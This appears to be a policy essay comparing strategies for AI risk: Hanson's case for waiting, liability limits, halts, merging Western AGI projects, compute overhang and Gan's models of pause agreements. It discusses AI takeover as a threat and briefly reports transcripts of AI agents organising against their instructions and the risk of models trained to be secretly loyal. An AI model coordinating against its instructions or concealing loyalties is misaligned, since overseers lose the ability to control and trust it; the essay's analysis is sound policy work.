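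Hanson saw two reasons to delay alignment research if AI capability grows without a sudden leap. People will know more later about how AI systems work and how businesses use them. They will also have more to spend, since money saved now can grow. At 5% a year above inflation, a research fund quadruples in about 28 years. Hanson compared early alignment research to asking people in the year 1000 to start a field studying nuclear war or social media addiction. He wanted a field to start only shortly before anyone needs it, and worried that decades of early warnings would teach the public to dismiss a later warning about a real danger.

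Robin Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes the future he expects if AI develops like energy or transport. Many suppliers would sell systems of similar ability at similar prices, and these would improve gradually and replace people task by task. AIs would then mostly help or harm people through familiar roles, such as employer, supplier or soldier, in which competition already limits the harm. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars where customers wanted them, the company would notice and replace it. An AI that seized control of a company or an army would be staging a coup, which Hanson thought the world already had reasonable ways of handling. For accidents that hurt bystanders, he recommended liability insurance.

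He ended with a question for people who reject Yudkowsky's sudden leap but still want to work on AI risk now. If AI progress isn't unusually uneven, why is early work on control especially valuable? Two answers from the cases above are that some research has to happen in sequence and that later researchers can build on early results. But neither answer makes all early research worthwhile, so his question is a good test of any particular project.

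Hanson's advice to wait also depends on when he expects human-level AI, which he told AI Impacts was probably at least a century away. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, thought these long timelines explained a lot of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. That seems right. Small gains imply that people will see AGI approaching, and Hanson's own rule is to start work once they do, so small gains alone do not imply that people should wait.

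In 2022, he wrote that no recent machine-learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. The attack on Hugging Face, though not a coup, gave researchers over a thousand transcripts of AI agents organising themselves against their instructions. These transcripts are the sort of concrete detail he wanted to wait for. By his standard, work on controlling groups of agents is no longer premature, though work on designs that nobody can yet describe might still be premature.

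Hanson (2023) returned to the subject after the release of ChatGPT in *AI risk, again*, which noted calls to slow or stop AI until researchers could control it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to one of his posts, quotes him as expecting a transition lasting roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months. A decade is plenty of time for many kinds of safety work, but people would have to start before the transition on a problem that needs fifteen years of experiments.

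Liability is the weakest part of his case. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most its $1 trillion value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. Insurance could cover somewhat more, but no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, and nobody could sue after an AI takeover. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that some liability makes sense but will not ultimately remove the incentive to race.

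### Four strategies and what they assume

People who disagree about strategy often seem to disagree about takeoff. The table compares four positions.

| Strategy | Expected gains | Competitors | Main danger | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation and competition (Sacks) | Small | Several strong American companies | Corporate and state power combined | Keep the companies competing |
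| Waiting (Hanson) | Small, over a long time | Many similar suppliers | Ordinary accidents and coups | Save resources until problems are concrete |
| Many partial measures (MacAskill) | Small but possibly very rapid | One or several | AI takeover, at 1–40% | Use each generation of AI to help align the next |
| Global halt (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Any size | Any number | Superintelligence kills everyone | Stop development worldwide |

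Sacks's strategy follows from his assumptions if the danger is one organisation holding all the power. To extend it to misaligned AI, he would also need to show that one company's systems can contain another's, and that several companies will not all hand over control to systems with similar flaws.

MacAskill's strategy depends on gains being small enough for each generation of AI to help with the next. It makes less sense if a single gain takes AI from harmless to uncontrollable. How much risk would remain also depends on which estimate in his wide range is right. Five measures that each remove a tenth of the remaining risk would reduce a 5% chance of takeover to about 3%, but a 40% chance only to about 24%. Someone whose estimate is near the top of his range could reasonably use the same measures and still want a halt.

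Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for halting development rests on the claim that alignment would fail almost every time, so it holds even if developers reach superintelligence gradually and no single project leads. Close competition affects only who has to stop. When several companies in two countries are within months of one another, a halt by one company or country would delay superintelligence very little.

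Their strategy also depends on pessimism about people. Kraus recalls that in April 2022, in an ostensible April Fool's post, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". The companies' pauses in 2026 are slight evidence against his claim that humanity wouldn't try very hard, though probably not enough to change his mind.

Some of the disagreement between supporters of partial measures and supporters of a halt is about messaging rather than technology. A review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes "incrementalists" who think a moderate message keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. Each group believes its own message and also thinks it is the more persuasive one. The 2026 polls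 show that many people are worried, which helps both groups, but they don't establish which message caused the worry or what voters would accept.

### Merging the Western projects

Strategies can also aim to change the conditions, as in the proposal to combine all Western AGI development into a single project. This would end close competition among Western companies without making capability gains any larger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power. It tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, and that no one should be very confident that it would be good.

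A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled computing power could lengthen the Western lead, leaving more time for a pause later. But the project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own developers, stealing more technology or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to slow down once the project was ahead.

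The American lead could shrink if both the United States and China merged their AI companies. In a simplified example, the leading American company is 12 months from some milestone and the leading Chinese one is 18 months away. Each country could merge three equal companies, and tripling the computing power makes research about 1.7 times as fast. If only the United States merges its companies, it reaches the milestone in about 7 months and leads by 11. If both countries do, China arrives after about 10 months, and the American lead falls from 6 months to about 3.5.

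A merger could also either improve or weaken security. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get more help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to stop smaller groups from obtaining stolen models than to stop China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

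The main argument against merging is that it concentrates power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. If a few insiders trained its AI to be secretly loyal to them, fewer outsiders could find out. The government could impose checks, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But officials could later remove those checks, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

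Forethought's judgement also depends on what would happen without a merger. Forethought thought governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. Two years later, the White House accord is voluntary and the most ambitious federal bill is still a draft, so this looks less certain now. That strengthens the case for a merger somewhat, but also raises doubts about whether the same government would build good checks into the merged project.

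### Whether a pause now costs time later

Slowing development would keep gains small, or at least spread them over more time. But a pause can also make later gains larger, because chips continue to pile up while developers wait, and developers can use all of those chips at once when they resume. This stock of unused computing power is called a compute overhang.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs, without fully endorsing, an argument for going faster early on, based on Sam Altman's statements about OpenAI's strategy. The argument is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to what they see. It might therefore be better to use up the overhang now if this makes takeoff longer, even if AGI arrives sooner. The argument also assumes that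 today's leading developers are relatively few and cautious, and so can coordinate more easily than later ones could.

One commenter guessed that better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better hardware. If so, a six-month pause would shorten the later period by about three months, because hardware keeps improving during the pause. The pause would be worthwhile if a later month is worth less than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research as a month before it, which would make an early pause counterproductive. But if today's models are already as useful for research as Amodei believes, the months gained now may be worth nearly as much as those lost later.

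The strongest objection in the comments is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies have some control over when they build a system but less over how quickly it leads to the next one. Building systems sooner in the hope of a slower takeoff could therefore bring the danger forward without reducing it.

### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator who slows AI development might want to promise that the risk will stay low and that the delay will not let a foreign rival catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when the regulator can keep both promises. The first becomes a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month, and the second becomes a deadline for each capability milestone. Whether a developer can meet both depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

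Gan's example again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. The risk ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be 57 times the combined ceiling, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so the research takes about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as that, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could both stay under the ceiling and finish on time.

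Gan proposes that the developer first do only safety research, then follow its original development path after a delay. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that waits 12 months can repeat that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If the developer must use the rest for safety, it can't use that computing power to rush ahead. The table compares versions of this policy, assuming safety research has a productivity of 1.

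| Policy | Minimum productivity to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe at productivity 1 | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety work, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 12 months of safety work, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% on safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

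The most cautious version leaves an 8% risk at its minimum productivity of 0.69. It also gives customers nothing until month 30, which would be very hard for a company that pays for its chips out of sales.

These results follow from assumptions, as Gan emphasises, and nearly all the assumptions favour learning early. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year-long pause would cut the risk to 40%, a figure that also comes from the AI Futures Project. Much of the benefit in the table therefore follows from that choice. The example also assumes that what researchers learn from weak models protects equally well against strong ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the most cautious version would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumed.

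Slowing down can increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits capability research and stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. But Gan assumes that gaining capability quickly is no more dangerous than gaining it slowly, which people who worry about an overhang would dispute.

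### Why a pause agreement may run out

Even a leader that is a year ahead would eventually need its rival to pause too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. In its main example, the follower is six months behind but would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower would slow down because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

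If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly restarted after one year could catch up in 8.6 months, while one that restarted after two years could catch up in 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to detect a secret restart before the follower catches up.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1 if they race. If *q* is the chance of catching a cheater in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

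*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least 32%. Keeping it there requires more inspections as the available time shrinks, and the countries will pay for inspections only as long as cooperating is still better than racing. In the main example they stop being willing to pay after 18.9 months. The next table shows how this date changes with the conditions.

| Conditions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
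|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries verify equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Equal capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power | Never starts |

All of these last less than three years. The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China would pause development for five years, from 2035 to 2040. It would therefore need much cheaper monitoring or much larger gains from cooperation than Gan's example allows.

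The dates are no more reliable than the payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. With the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. With a 25% risk, the agreement can barely start. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss, although in the main example the leader would still reach the end of takeoff first.

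The more general result, that growing computing power leaves less time to respond, does not depend on particular payoffs. It makes close competition a problem for anyone who wants an international halt, because near-equals have the least time to respond to cheating. That time also depends on how the follower makes progress. In Gan's example, a follower that relies mostly on copying leaves enough time for an agreement at the start, but one that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in six months, too soon for an agreement to begin. Chinese models were about four to seven months behind in 2026, so how much their developers depend on American advances could matter as much to a treaty as the size of the gap.
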